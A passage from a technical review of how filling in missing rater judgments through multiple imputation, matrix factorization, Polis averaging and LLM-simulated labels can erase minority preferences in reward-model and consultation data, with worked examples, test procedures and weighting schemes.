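Drawing Dalia's type once per copy keeps her filled-in responses consistent with one another. Suppose she has made one judgment typical of type B and is missing judgments on three items. On each of these, type B raters choose response 2 with probability 0.8 and type A raters with probability 0.1. If the software draws her type first, it fills in response 2 for all three items in 34% of copies. If it draws each response separately, using her average probability of 0.57, this happens in only 18%. Both methods give the right split of responses on each item,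 but separate draws produce too few people who consistently hold the minority view.

Multiple imputation can't correct for differences between rater types if the model leaves out rater type. Suppose half the cells for each type are missing, and the model fills them all by drawing response 1 with probability 0.76. On average, response 1's share falls from 90% to 83% among type A raters and rises from 20% to 48% among type B raters, so the gap between the types shrinks from 70 points to 35. Every imputed copy has this same error, so the variance between copies doesn't reflect it. Murray advises including as many variables as possible, since leaving out a relevant one usually does more harm than including an irrelevant one. No dataset records rater type directly, so the model has to use past judgments as a proxy.

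*An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* identifies computation as the main drawback, whereas *Calibrated Bayes, for Statistics in General, and Missing Data in Particular* (2011) considers the extra work no great burden. The burden depends on the analysis. Calculating a percentage five times is trivial, but training five reward models takes five times as much computation as training one. Näf also warns that the standard rules can understate uncertainty with some popular imputation methods. He suggests resampling the data and repeating the whole imputation each time, which he did 30 times in his example.

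### How low-rank methods lose a small group

Matrix factorization describes raters by a few shared patterns, so it may leave out a small group's pattern. Singular value decomposition shows how this can happen by splitting a table into separate patterns and giving each a singular value, which measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for.

Suppose 100 raters have each judged 50 items, with a choice of a recorded as +1 and b as −1. Ninety raters share one set of answers and ten share another. The two groups agree on half the items and disagree on the other half, which makes their patterns orthogonal. A group of n raters with identical answers to m items then has a singular value of √(nm):

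√(90 × 50) ≈ 67 and √(10 × 50) ≈ 22

Many matrix-completion methods shrink the singular values by soft thresholding, which subtracts a fixed amount λ from each one and sets any negative results to zero. *A Singular Value Thresholding Algorithm for Matrix Completion* (Cai, Candès and Shen, 2008) uses this approach. *Regularization methods for learning incomplete matrices* (Mazumder, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2009) introduced Soft-Impute, which fills the empty cells with a first guess, then alternates between applying the threshold and updating the guesses until they settle.

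With λ = 25, the majority's singular value falls from 67 to 42. The predictions for its raters shrink from ±1 to ±0.63 but still have the correct sign. The minority's singular value falls to zero, which removes its pattern from the predictions. In this matrix, a pattern remains only if at least 13 raters share it.

The prediction for the ten minority raters is now zero on every item, which means no preference. But many methods subtract each item's mean before looking for patterns and add it back afterwards. The departures from the means form a single pattern with a singular value of 30, which the threshold reduces to 5, a sixth of its size. On an item where the groups disagree and the majority chose a, the mean is 0.8. A minority rater's actual departure from that mean is −1.8, but the method shrinks it to −0.3. Adding back the mean gives a prediction of 0.5, which means a. The method therefore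 predicts the majority's answer for all ten minority raters on every item where the groups disagree.

Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, prove a similar result for recommender systems. In their main model, the majority and minority like entirely different items. If the cutoff falls between the two groups' singular values, the system keeps all the majority's patterns and none of the minority's, and recommends popular items to everyone. They also trained a language model to recommend books using Goodreads data. These data don't fully meet the model's assumptions, but the language model still mostly recommended popular books to readers with niche tastes. In preference data, everyone judges the same two responses, so the groups usually overlap more.

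Recruiting equal numbers from each group may not be enough. *The Price of Fair PCA* (2018) shows that principal component analysis, a closely related technique, can represent one group worse than another of the same size.

### When shrinkage helps

Shrinkage is useful because it removes patterns that arose by chance. If all 100 raters had chosen by tossing a coin, the largest singular value would still be about √100 + √50, or 17, and a method without a threshold could treat the corresponding pattern as a rater type. The pattern shared by ten raters has a singular value of 22, which is above this chance level. A pattern shared by five raters would have a singular value of about 16, so its size alone couldn't distinguish it from chance.

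The same reasoning applies to a single rater's history. Let τ² be the variance of raters' true departures from the average and σ² the variance of the noise in each judgment. If both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of a rater's departure from n judgments is the observed average departure multiplied by

k = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

If a rater has given three scores, τ² is 1 and σ² is 9, then k is 0.25 and the estimate keeps a quarter of the observed departure. The expected squared error is 3 if the researcher uses the full departure, 1 if they ignore it, and 0.75 with shrinkage. If disagreement were mostly real, with τ² at 9 and σ² at 1, k would be 0.96 and the estimate would keep almost all of the departure.

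Shrinkage reduces the average error across raters and improves predictions for most of them, but it makes predictions worse for the most unusual ones. In the noisy example, a rater whose true taste lies three points from the mean has an expected squared error of 5.25 with shrinkage and 3 without it.

Real chatbot preferences provide some evidence for shrinkage. On Community Alignment, LoRe nearly memorized its training data. Eldagla and colleagues' model, which used stronger penalties, reproduced only 72.5% of its training choices but predicted 67% of the held-out ones, six points more than LoRe. Removing the penalty on the personal weights didn't make them useful, so the penalty was not suppressing a signal the model could have used.

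They also predicted each rater's choices with the weights of another rater picked at random. On PRISM and Community Alignment, this made almost no difference. With simulated raters who had strong individual tastes, it lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points. Strong shrinkage would have made predictions much worse for the simulated raters, but it did little harm on the real data, at least for differences that this kind of model can detect.

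### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to keep more patterns by using a higher rank or a weaker penalty. In the example with 100 raters, a threshold of 18 would remove most chance patterns and leave the minority's singular value at about 4. Mazumder and colleagues suggest "unshrinking" the remaining patterns afterward by re-estimating their sizes from the observed judgments. This could restore the minority's pattern to full strength, but it can't bring back a pattern the threshold has removed. Some of the extra patterns will be noise, and this risk is greater in sparse data. In van Buuren's simulation with weak predictors, the softImpute software at its default settings made the data too varied. The share of extreme cases rose from 10% to about 18%, and the squared error was seven times that of filling with means.

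Another option is to give each group its own penalty or model. If a researcher knew which ten raters formed the minority and analysed them separately, chance patterns would reach a singular value of only about 10, well below the group's pattern at 22. Chen and Bayati's method also varies the penalty, but to help less active raters rather than those with rare tastes. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) reduced the worst-off group's excess error by about a quarter in one simulation, but raised the average error.

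*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares several such remedies for reward models. Its own method trains a separate model for each preference group, then trains a single model to reproduce all their predictions. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly for minority and majority groups in PersonalLLM, whose raters are simulated, and DSP, which contains several preference styles.

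| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary personalised model (P-RLHF) | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Fairness penalty | 71.3 | 90.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 |
| More weight on minority data | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

Giving minority data more weight lowered the majority's accuracy by two points on DSP, while PAFO improved accuracy for both groups on both datasets. But PAFO requires each rater's group label during training, and preference datasets don't usually include one. Researchers would have to infer the groups from the judgments, which is hardest for small groups with few recorded judgments.

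Random draws require no group labels, but in the two-type example they produce a larger squared error and misplace minority views. Researchers also need a method that can draw one of the available choices. Näf cites a benchmark in which only 21 of 73 imputation methods could handle categories without producing values between them.

Researchers can also leave a cell empty, which avoids attributing an invented view to anyone but leaves the gap. The rule for choosing those cells matters, as it did with SimLabel's confidence filter. Suppose a researcher fills a cell only if the model gives an answer a probability of at least 85%. In the two-type example, the model can give a probability of up to 90% that a type A rater will choose response 1, but never more than 80% that a type B rater will choose response 2. The researcher would therefore add only judgments for response 1, however long the raters'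 histories. It would be safer to fill cells based on how much data there is about the rater, for instance by requiring a minimum number of past judgments on items where the types tend to disagree.

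## Testing whether minority views survive

A filled cell looks the same whether the prediction reflects the rater's own view or just the common one. To measure smoothing, researchers have to hide some real judgments, predict them and count how many predictions are right. Most of the hidden judgments come from common types of rater, so a useful test also gives this count separately for each type.

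### Hiding judgments and scoring the predictions

The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside some of each rater's real judgments before doing anything else with the data.
2. Fill the matrix using the remaining judgments.
3. Compare the predictions with the hidden judgments, first overall and then for each rater type.
4. Score the judgments in which a rater opposed the majority separately from those in which the rater agreed with it.
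5. Score some simple baselines in the same way.

Suppose a researcher hides 100 judgments, 80 made by majority raters and 20 by minority raters. A method predicts 90% of the majority judgments correctly but only 45% of the minority ones, so its overall accuracy is (72 + 9) / 100 = 81%. A method that got 80% right in both groups would look slightly worse by overall accuracy.

The minority figure has a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 20) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 23% to 67%. The researcher can conclude that the method is less accurate for minority raters but can't tell whether it beats guessing. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes about 100 minority judgments. If only 2% of judgments come from minority raters, the researcher would have to hide about 5,000 judgments at random to get that many.

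Hiding a different tenth of the judgments in each of ten runs allows testing on every judgment while training on 90% of them each time. The number of raters also matters, because if all 20 minority judgments came from two people, the test would mostly measure how well the method predicts those two. Resampling whole raters rather than single judgments gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty.

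A test has to hold out related judgments together. The three pairs from a single choice in Community Alignment all have the same winner, so a model trained on two of them can easily predict the third. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this by holding out whole conversation turns.

Hiding judgments at random can also make the test too easy, since real gaps may not be random. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter test, which took samples of 500 survey respondents and removed half the answers to a question in five different ways. In some of these, people with high or low values were more likely to lose their answers. With preference data, a researcher could hide more judgments from raters who chose the less popular response. This would show how badly the method fails if such raters tend to skip items, but not whether they do tend to skip them.

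### Simple baselines

Four baselines help to show where a method's accuracy comes from:

| Baseline | What it means if the method does better |
|---|---|
| The majority's choice on each item | The method adds something to the common view |
| The rater's own most frequent judgment | The method has learned more than the rater's habits |
| One model for all raters | Modeling raters separately helps |
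| A model fitted to another rater, picked at random | The gain depends on this particular rater's data |

The last baseline, swapping raters' weights, would have cast doubt on LoRe's original result on PRISM. The formatting error revealed the chosen response regardless of whose weights the model used, so the swap should have made little difference.

If a method does no better than these baselines, either the raters don't differ much or the method can't detect how they differ. Testing it on simulated raters with known tastes can help show which. In one run with 60 simulated raters, Eldagla and colleagues' individual rater models predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single shared model, so their method can detect strong differences.

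### When a rater opposed the majority

Each rater should be compared with the majority of the other raters. If three people judge an item and split two to one, the dissenter disagrees with both of the others. For each of the other two, the remaining raters are tied, so there is no majority. Counting the rater's own vote would make it look as if those two had agreed with one.

Items with few raters often have no clear majority. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined MultiPref, a preference dataset in which two experts and two other raters judged each item. The experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, so their "majority" on those items depended on a tie-breaking rule. The estimated rate of disagreement between the experts and the other pair ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule. Scoring dissent only on items with a clear majority is safer, though it leaves out some of the most contested ones.

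Always predicting the majority's choice would have matched about 80% of all harmlessness judgments in *PERSONAJUDGE*, but none of the dissenting ones. The simulated raters matched 49% of all judgments, including some of the dissenting ones.

But even a very good method will miss many dissenting judgments, because some are slips. In the earlier example with two rater types, 16 of the 24 judgments against the majority came from the minority type. A model given everyone's type that always predicted the most likely answer would get those 16 right and miss the other 8, scoring 67%. A method can also score well on dissent by predicting it too often, so researchers need to report its accuracy on the other judgments too.

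### Finding rater types without circularity

Scoring by rater type requires sorting raters, and a researcher who uses the same judgments to sort them and to test the predictions can seem to find types that don't exist. For example, many people might judge nine items by tossing a coin, and the researcher might divide them into those who mostly chose a and those who mostly chose b. On these nine items, the first group would have chosen a 64% of the time on average and the second group 36%. On a tenth item, both groups would choose a half the time.

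To avoid this, the researcher can divide each rater's judgments into three parts, one for sorting raters, one for fitting the model and one for testing it. This takes many judgments from each rater. Each part would contain only about six judgments for a typical PRISM rater and about 22 for a typical Community Alignment rater.

Grouping users with the method being tested can hide its errors on minority views. *P-GenRM* (2026) presents a personalised reward model that predicted 65.32% of PRISM preferences correctly. When its developers weighted each group of users equally, accuracy was almost the same, at 65.21%, and they concluded that the model did not favour the most common personas. But they had formed the groups with their own clustering method. If that method overlooked a rare taste, the people who share it would be scattered across several groups, and so would the errors in predicting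 their preferences.

Clustering results also depend on the software's settings. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 public consultations on Polis, an online platform where people agree or disagree with short statements. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups and updates the groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result. Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone. In the 112 consultations where he could compare the results, the number of groups stayed the same in 70, rose in 33, and fell in 9. Polis also searches only for two to five groups, so it looks for a division even where there is none.

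Researchers should sort the raters again using a different half of the items and check whether the same people are grouped together. They can also shuffle the judgments within each column, which destroys any real types, and see whether the software still finds equally distinct groups.

### How consistently raters judge

A method can't reliably predict a choice that the rater wouldn't reliably repeat, so the natural ceiling on its accuracy is how often raters agree with their own earlier judgments.

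The ten-person retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a rough idea of this ceiling for chatbot preferences:

| First judgment | Same response preferred again | Rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 6 points |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 9 points |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 5 points |

The standard errors treat the judgments as independent, but the judgments come from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Because slight preferences had low consistency, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong ones. That makes the scores easier to interpret, but it could also remove minority views that people hold only mildly.

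Self-agreement is not a strict limit on accuracy, because the second judgment is as noisy as the first. If a rater chooses the likelier of two responses with probability m each time, then

self-agreement = m² + (1 − m)²

best possible accuracy = m

If a rater chooses the likelier response with probability m = 0.8, they repeat 68% of their choices, but a model that always predicted that response would be right 80% of the time. If instead some choices are completely stable and the rest are coin tosses, the model's best possible accuracy equals the rater's self-agreement rate. So, if tastes are stable and the two judgments are independent, a self-agreement rate of 68% implies a ceiling on accuracy between 68% and 80%. The range is about 74% to 85% for strong preferences and 59% to 71% for slight ones.

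The ceiling may also differ between rater types. If the minority raters in the first example repeat 90% of their choices, a perfect model might get up to 95% right, and a score of 45% is very poor. If they repeat only 60%, the ceiling is at most 72%. Researchers therefore need to retest enough people of each type.

Agreement between groups of raters cannot replace a retest. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares ways of placing advertisements in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its human judgments into random halves and estimated overall preferences from each half. The estimates were nearly identical, with reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966 in the study's two conditions. But the researchers warn that these figures do not set a ceiling on human performance. Averages over many people can be stable even if each person's choices vary.

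### How Polis fills missing votes

Polis uses one of the simplest forms of imputation. It records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, then fills each missing vote with the average vote on that statement (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). It leaves out people who have voted on fewer than seven statements. It then uses the filled matrix to draw a two-dimensional map of participants and divide them into groups.

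Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people toward the centre of the map. The software measures positions from the average, so every filled vote counts as zero. If two people hold the same views but one has voted on all 100 statements and the other on a typical 25, the second starts roughly a quarter as far from the centre as the first.

Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by √(C/C_p), where C is the number of statements and C_p is the number that person has voted on. Someone who has voted on 25 of 100 statements gets a factor of 2, which places them about half as far out as if they had voted on all of them. Small and colleagues chose the square root because a full correction gave too much weight to people's first few votes. The correction doesn't change a person's direction from the centre, which still depends on the few votes they cast.

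The filled votes affect who belongs to which group, but Polis calculates each group's support for a statement from real votes only. This limits the damage, but if Polis puts a minority participant in the wrong group, it will count that person's real votes toward that group's support.

### A test on 14 public consultations

Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, tested whether more complex methods preserve the structure of opinion. They used 14 consultations: seven from Polis, three from a similar platform called Remesh and four from the French platform Make.org. The smallest had 126 participants discussing the future of an American city, and the largest had 54,421 discussing the future of Europe in 22 languages. The researchers kept only votes for or against a proposition, and used 70% of them for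 training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for testing.

They compared five families of methods:

- Collaborative filtering, based on similar participants or similar propositions
- Nearest neighbour, which copies a person's vote on the proposition with the most similar text
- Factorization machines, a relative of matrix factorization, including a version called STUMP that also uses the text of the propositions
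- SBGCL, a neural network that treats the votes as links between people and propositions
- Qwen3-8B, a language model that read a person's past votes and predicted the next one

They ran the language model on only three consultations because the largest would have required 250 million predictions. The list does not include the proposition average, which is both the simplest baseline and the method Polis uses.

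They measured individual accuracy by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of "for" votes and the share of "against" votes that a method predicts correctly. A method that always predicts "for" scores 50%, even if 80% of votes are in favour. They then measured the structure of opinion in three ways.

The approval-rate hit ratio is the share of propositions whose approval rate after filling falls within the 95% confidence interval based on the real votes. If 30 of 40 people approve of a proposition, that interval runs from about 60% to 86%, so an approval rate of 90% after filling would be a miss.

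Consensus distortion measures the errors for groups, such as people with the same politics. For group c and proposition j, the gap is

Δ_cj = |predicted approval − real approval|

A proposition's distortion is the largest gap for any group, and the overall score is the average distortion across propositions. The researchers calculated the score from the hidden votes in the three consultations that recorded group attributes.

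Community stability measures whether people who voted alike still cluster together after the matrix is filled in. The researchers sorted everyone with at least ten votes into clusters, filled in the matrix, and then sorted the same people again into the same number of clusters. A score of 100 means the clusters are identical, and 0 means they match no better than chance.

| Measure | Ideal | Best result | Share of its variation explained by balanced accuracy (R²) |
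|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-rate hit ratio | 95 or more | no method above 95 in any consultation | 0.05 |
| Consensus distortion | 0 | 21.7 (average) | 0.13, for political groups |
| Community stability | 100 | 22.9 (average) | 0.14 |

Balanced accuracy barely predicted how well a method did on these measures. SBGCL had the highest balanced accuracy but came fifth on the hit ratio and community stability and sixth on consensus distortion. Nearest neighbour did well on the hit ratio and consensus distortion but had limited accuracy and the lowest community stability. Collaborative filtering was accurate and had the most stable communities, but it did worst on almost everything else. Lequeu and colleagues consider STUMP the best compromise but conclude that no method preserved the structure of opinion well enough for democratic use.

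Giving the methods more votes per participant improved balanced accuracy and consensus distortion but barely changed the hit ratio or community stability.

Lequeu and colleagues also explain why equal accuracy for every group is not enough to show that a method preserves disagreement. Suppose one group supports the first of two propositions and opposes the second, while another group does the reverse. A method that predicts 50% support for both propositions in each group is equally wrong about both, so it looks fair even though its predictions show no disagreement between them.

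### How much of the distortion is real

The hit ratio depends on how a method records its predictions. Lequeu and colleagues' framework fills each missing vote with a definite "for" or "against". If 30 of 40 voters approve of a proposition and another 960 people have not voted, a method that can't tell people apart will predict "for" every time and raise approval to 99%. A low hit ratio may therefore come from rounding predictions to the most likely vote. Random draws would keep approval near 75% and pass the test, but they would assign many votes to the wrong people, as in the earlier two-type example, so a high hit ratio doesn't show that a method preserves minority views.

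Consensus distortion has a different problem, because small samples produce large gaps by chance. Suppose that 70% of each of three groups approve of a proposition and a method predicts exactly 70% for each. The hidden votes will still differ from the prediction:

| Hidden votes per group | Average gap for one group | Average of the largest of three gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 points | 56 points |
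| 5 | 17 points | 26 points |
| 10 | 11 points | 19 points |
| 25 | 7 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 4 points | 6 points |

With ten hidden votes per group, a perfect method would score 19, close to the best published result of 21.7. In two of the three consultations used for this measure, propositions averaged only about six votes each, so a 15% test set has fewer than one vote per proposition. The third averaged about 650. Lequeu and colleagues included only groups with at least 25 members, but few of those members may have a hidden vote on a given proposition. The published score also averages only the propositions that met their criteria, so it may contain less noise than these figures suggest. Some of the 21.7 points must still be noise, which would weaken any correlation with accuracy.

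To test whether filling in the matrix preserves each group's views, a researcher could randomly split the group's members into halves A and B, then compare B's real approval rates with both A's real rates and the rates predicted for B. If the predictions are at least as close as A's rates, filling in the matrix estimates the group's opinion about as well as asking other members of the same group.

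Community stability needs a similar reference. The researcher could split the propositions randomly in half and cluster the same people twice, using their real votes on each half. If the two sets of clusters match with a score of only 25, the filled matrix's 22.9 is nearly as good as can be expected, but if they score 80, the filled matrix has lost most of the structure. The original clusters come from a sparse matrix and may partly reflect who voted on what, so some change after filling could be an improvement.

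These problems cast more doubt on the size of the distortion than on the main finding. Every method used the same votes, and SBGCL still did not score best on the other measures despite its high accuracy.

### What votes can show about chatbot preferences

Voting on a proposition differs from choosing between two chatbot responses. Dalia might agree that chatbots should respect religion but still choose a secular reply because it is clearer. Political opponents might both prefer short answers. The groups that appear in public consultations may therefore be absent from preference data or matter less there.

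The voting data are also biased towards agreement. Gelauff found that 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. One reason may be the formula that Polis used from 2018 to 2025 to decide which statements to show. Other things being equal, it gave a statement with ten votes in favour 121 times the weight of one with ten votes against. Hidden votes from such consultations come disproportionately from popular statements. Preference data have no similar tendency towards approval, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary.

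The finding that individual accuracy and the structure of opinion need separate tests also applies to preferences, but the size of the distortion and the ranking of methods may well differ. To calculate approval rates for groups, researchers also need many judgments of the same item, which PRISM and HelpSteer3-Preference cannot provide.

### The closest test on preference data

The nearest equivalent for chatbot preferences models countries rather than individual raters. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM data from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The researchers started with a general reward model and trained a separate version for each country. They then tested each version on all of that country's held-out pairs, and again on only the held-out pairs where the country's raters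 had disagreed with the general model.

| Training method | Correct on all pairs | Correct where raters opposed the general model |
|---|---|---|
| All of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Only pairs that opposed the general model | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Oh and colleagues' method | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| The same method after tuning | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Ordinary training produced a respectable overall score but recovered little of what set the raters apart from the general model. Training only on the opposing pairs, where the raters disagreed with the general model, recovered more of these differences but lowered the overall score. Oh and colleagues' method also trains on opposing pairs, but it gives less weight to those where the general model was most confident, since the raters may have made a mistake. It raised accuracy on the opposing pairs without lowering the overall score, though tuning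 removed most of that gain.

This is weaker evidence about minority views than it appears, because the "majority" preference is a reward model's prediction, not a count of raters. The general model predicted only 58.6% of these countries' preferences correctly, and many of its errors are probably ordinary ones that raters anywhere would have rejected. Oh and colleagues also caution that very high accuracy on the opposing pairs may indicate a biased model.

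The Community Alignment items that many raters judged would allow a better test. Ten or so judgments per item are too few to measure a minority's support on a single item, but the researcher could measure how much filling reduces the average difference between rater types across many items. In the earlier two-type example, filling reduced that difference from 70 points to 35. With two hidden minority judgments on each of 500 items, the standard error of the minority's average support would be about 1.6 points if the judgments were independent. The researcher would need separate judgments to decide which response each type favours, because otherwise chance differences would again look like real ones.

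## Training on a mixture of real and predicted judgments

A method that predicts held-out judgments well may still barely improve a reward model trained on its predictions. The predicted judgments help only if they contain information the reward model couldn't learn as easily from the real ones, and if that information improves the reward model more than the prediction errors harm it.

### What predicted labels can add

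Labels predicted from the matrix add no new observations of the rater. Suppose Dalia chose the religious reply on seven of ten items, so a method gives her a 70% chance of choosing it on each of 90 others. The estimate from all 100 cells is still 70%. Its standard error would be about 5 percentage points if all 100 were real choices, but it is about 14 because only ten are.

Any real gain must come from the method's assumptions or from information outside the matrix. Matrix factorization, for example, carries patterns from one rater to another, and a text model uses similarities in wording between items. But a reward model with the same assumptions and the same text could learn these patterns and similarities directly from the real judgments. That may be why Lowmanstone and colleagues found that adding predicted judgments mostly left test scores unchanged or lowered them.

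Labels from a language model do add outside information, which could help on items that nobody like Dalia has judged. They also add the model's biases, such as a stereotype of religious people or a preference for the response listed first, and these biases don't average out as the number of labels grows.

### A loss for both kinds of label

The per-rater Bradley-Terry model can learn from real and predicted judgments together by minimizing

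L = −Σ_u Σ_j w_uj [q_uj log p_uj + (1 − q_uj) log(1 − p_uj)]

where p_uj = σ(r_u(a_j) − r_u(b_j)) is the model's probability that rater u prefers response a on item j. The label q_uj is 1 if the rater chose a and 0 if the rater chose b. In a cell without a real judgment, it is the predicted probability of a. The weight w_uj is 1 for real judgments, usually less for predicted ones, and 0 for cells the researcher leaves empty. A pooled reward model uses the same loss with one r for everybody.

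Each label changes the difference between the two scores in proportion to w_uj(q_uj − p_uj). A soft label of 0.7 stops changing it once the model also predicts a 70% chance. If that label is rounded up to 1, it keeps moving the model toward certainty. If the soft labels are the model's own predictions, they have no effect at first, and later they only pull the model back toward those original predictions.

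A language model can also supply soft labels. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes asking the model to answer "A" or "B", taking the probability it gives each answer, and rescaling the two to sum to one. Probabilities of 0.42 and 0.18, for example, become 0.7 and 0.3. These labels need checking against real judgments, since a language model may give 95% to an answer that people choose 70% of the time.

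### How much the predicted labels should count

If a rater has n real judgments with weight 1 and m predicted judgments with weight w, the real judgments make up n / (n + wm) of the total weight. With 10 real and 90 predicted judgments at equal weight, the real share is 10%. Reducing the weight of the predicted judgments to 0.05 raises the real share to 10 / 14.5, or about 69%.

Giving every predicted judgment the same weight affects raters differently. If predicted judgments have a weight of 0.05 and real ones a weight of 1, real judgments make up 95% of the total weight for someone with 50 real and 50 predicted judgments, but 29% for someone with 2 real and 98 predicted. The least active raters therefore depend most on the predictions. To give every rater the same real share s, a researcher can set the weight of each rater's predicted judgments to n(1 − s) / (sm), where n is the rater's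 number of real judgments and m is the number of predicted ones.

The best weight depends on how wrong the predictions are for a particular rater. Suppose Amara chooses religious replies 30% of the time and Dalia 70%, and there are seven raters like Amara for every one like Dalia. Each has judged ten items. A method that can't tell them apart predicts the overall average, 35%, in the other 90 cells. If the model estimates a single rate for each rater, that estimate is the weighted average of the rater's real and predicted labels. The table shows its typical error (the root mean square) in percentage points:

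| Weight of each predicted label | Real share | Error for Amara | Error for Dalia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 14 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 10 | 15 |
| 1 | 10% | 5 | 32 |

The average error across all raters falls from 14 points to 11 and then to 8. A researcher who looked only at this average would choose equal weights, which more than double the error for Dalia. Her estimated rate would average 39% instead of 70%. The smaller weight keeps nearly half of Amara's gain and raises Dalia's error by about a point.

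Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, analysed such mixtures mathematically and tested them on data from several fields. They found that choosing the right weight for the added data is crucial, and that the error on real data follows a regular curve from which researchers can predict the best weight. Added data can reduce the error even when it is unrelated to the real data. They attribute this to Stein's paradox, in which pulling estimates of three or more quantities slightly toward any fixed point can lower their total squared error. As discussed earlier, this kind of shrinkage can make estimates less accurate for unusual raters.

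A gain in average accuracy doesn't prove that the predicted judgments contain information about individuals. Researchers can check this by shuffling each item's predicted labels among the raters and training again. If the gain remains, it came from shrinkage or from information about the items.

### Learning the weights

A researcher can also let the training process find the weights. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) does this with 45,000 human choices from Arena, a platform where members of the public compare chatbots' answers. It adds 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash, which picked the better response in other comparisons. Gemini's labels matched the human choice 68% of the time.

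With equal weights, the mixture produced a better reward model than Gemini's labels alone but did not beat the 45,000 human choices alone. Driss and colleagues then set aside 3,000 human choices on specialized prompts as a target set. They trained the reward model, calculated how a small change in each training example's weight would affect the loss on the target set, adjusted the weights and repeated these steps. With the learned weights, the mixture did better than the human choices alone. The test used 547 other choices by Arena users.

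Driss and colleagues also compare weighting with the common practice of training on all the data first and then fine-tuning on a few trusted examples. They prove that, for a simplified linear model, even a small systematic error in the first set of labels can leave a lasting error after fine-tuning. Choosing the training examples that give the best results on the trusted set removes the error as the data grow. Actual reward models don't meet the proof's assumptions, but the result is a reason not to rely on later training with real judgments to correct the bias in predicted ones.

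This study trained one reward model for everybody, and the target set determined whose preferences the weights helped it predict. If only 5% of the target choices came from people like Dalia, the weights would mostly improve predictions for others. A researcher could balance the target set by rater type, but would need many real judgments from each type. Even with 3,000 target choices, some runs fitted the target set too closely and got worse on the test set.

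### Adding simulated raters to subjective labels

Xu and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of ways to mix real and simulated judgments, using ratings of text. They trained a model called DEM-MoE on their five datasets to predict each rater's score from the text and the rater's identity and demographics. The model contains several small networks, called experts, and sends each pair of text and rater to the two or three that seem most suitable, so raters from similar groups can share an expert.

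The researchers simulated ratings by giving four language models persona prompts listing a rater's demographics and asking for a short explanation followed by a score. They compared the scores with real ratings and with a baseline that always predicts the dataset's mean. The table gives the average absolute error of the baseline and of LLaMA-3.3-70B, which did best overall. Safety ratings ran from 1 to 3, and all other ratings ran from 1 to 5.

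| Dataset | Error of the mean | Error of LLaMA | Correlation of LLaMA with real ratings | Effect of adding simulated ratings to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.815 | 0.778 | 0.47 | improvement |
| Safety | 0.829 | 0.488 | 0.20 | improvement |
| Politeness | 0.846 | 0.933 | 0.50 | little change |
| Doctor-patient communication | 0.873 | 1.015 | 0.23 | no improvement |
| Toxicity | 1.045 | 0.927 | 0.41 | not reported |

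LLaMA did worse than the mean on politeness and doctor-patient communication. OLMo-2-13B had a slightly smaller error than LLaMA on the doctor-patient ratings, at 0.989, but also did worse than the mean. The prompt's instruction to use the whole scale from 1 to 5 over many ratings may partly explain the poor doctor-patient results. On politeness, LLaMA's scores had the highest correlation with the real ones, so they tended to rise and fall with the real scores but were at the wrong level or too spread out. Rescaling them with some real ratings might have made them useful.

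LLaMA's low correlation suggests that its low error on safety came partly from giving the most common answer rather than from predicting individual ratings. If three quarters of ratings were 1 and the rest 3, for example, always answering 1 would give an average error of 0.5, while always answering the mean, 1.5, would give 0.75.

Xu and colleagues tried four ways of choosing which simulated raters to add:

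- Half as many simulated ratings as the text had real ones, from randomly chosen personas
- As many simulated ratings as real ones, also from random personas
- Enough ratings from random personas to bring every text up to the number of ratings on the most-rated text
- Ratings from a curated mix, in which half the personas were typical of a cluster of raters and half came from the clusters most unlike it

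For the curated mix, raters were clustered by their demographics and by the average and spread of their scores. Every persona had a combination of demographics that occurred in the real data, so none of the four methods could add a group that the recruiters had missed.

They combined each set with the real ratings in three ways. One was to train on the simulated ratings first and then on the real ones. Another was to train on both together with equal weight. The third also trained on both together, but multiplied the loss on each simulated rating x from a persona in cluster c by

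w_x = A(x) × 1/T(c) × 1/P_c

A(x) is higher when the language model's ratings for the persona's demographic groups are closer to real ones. T(c) reflects the language model's error for the persona's cluster, and P_c is the share of raters in that cluster. Real ratings have a weight of 1. The formula gives more weight to personas that the language model simulates accurately and to those from rare groups.

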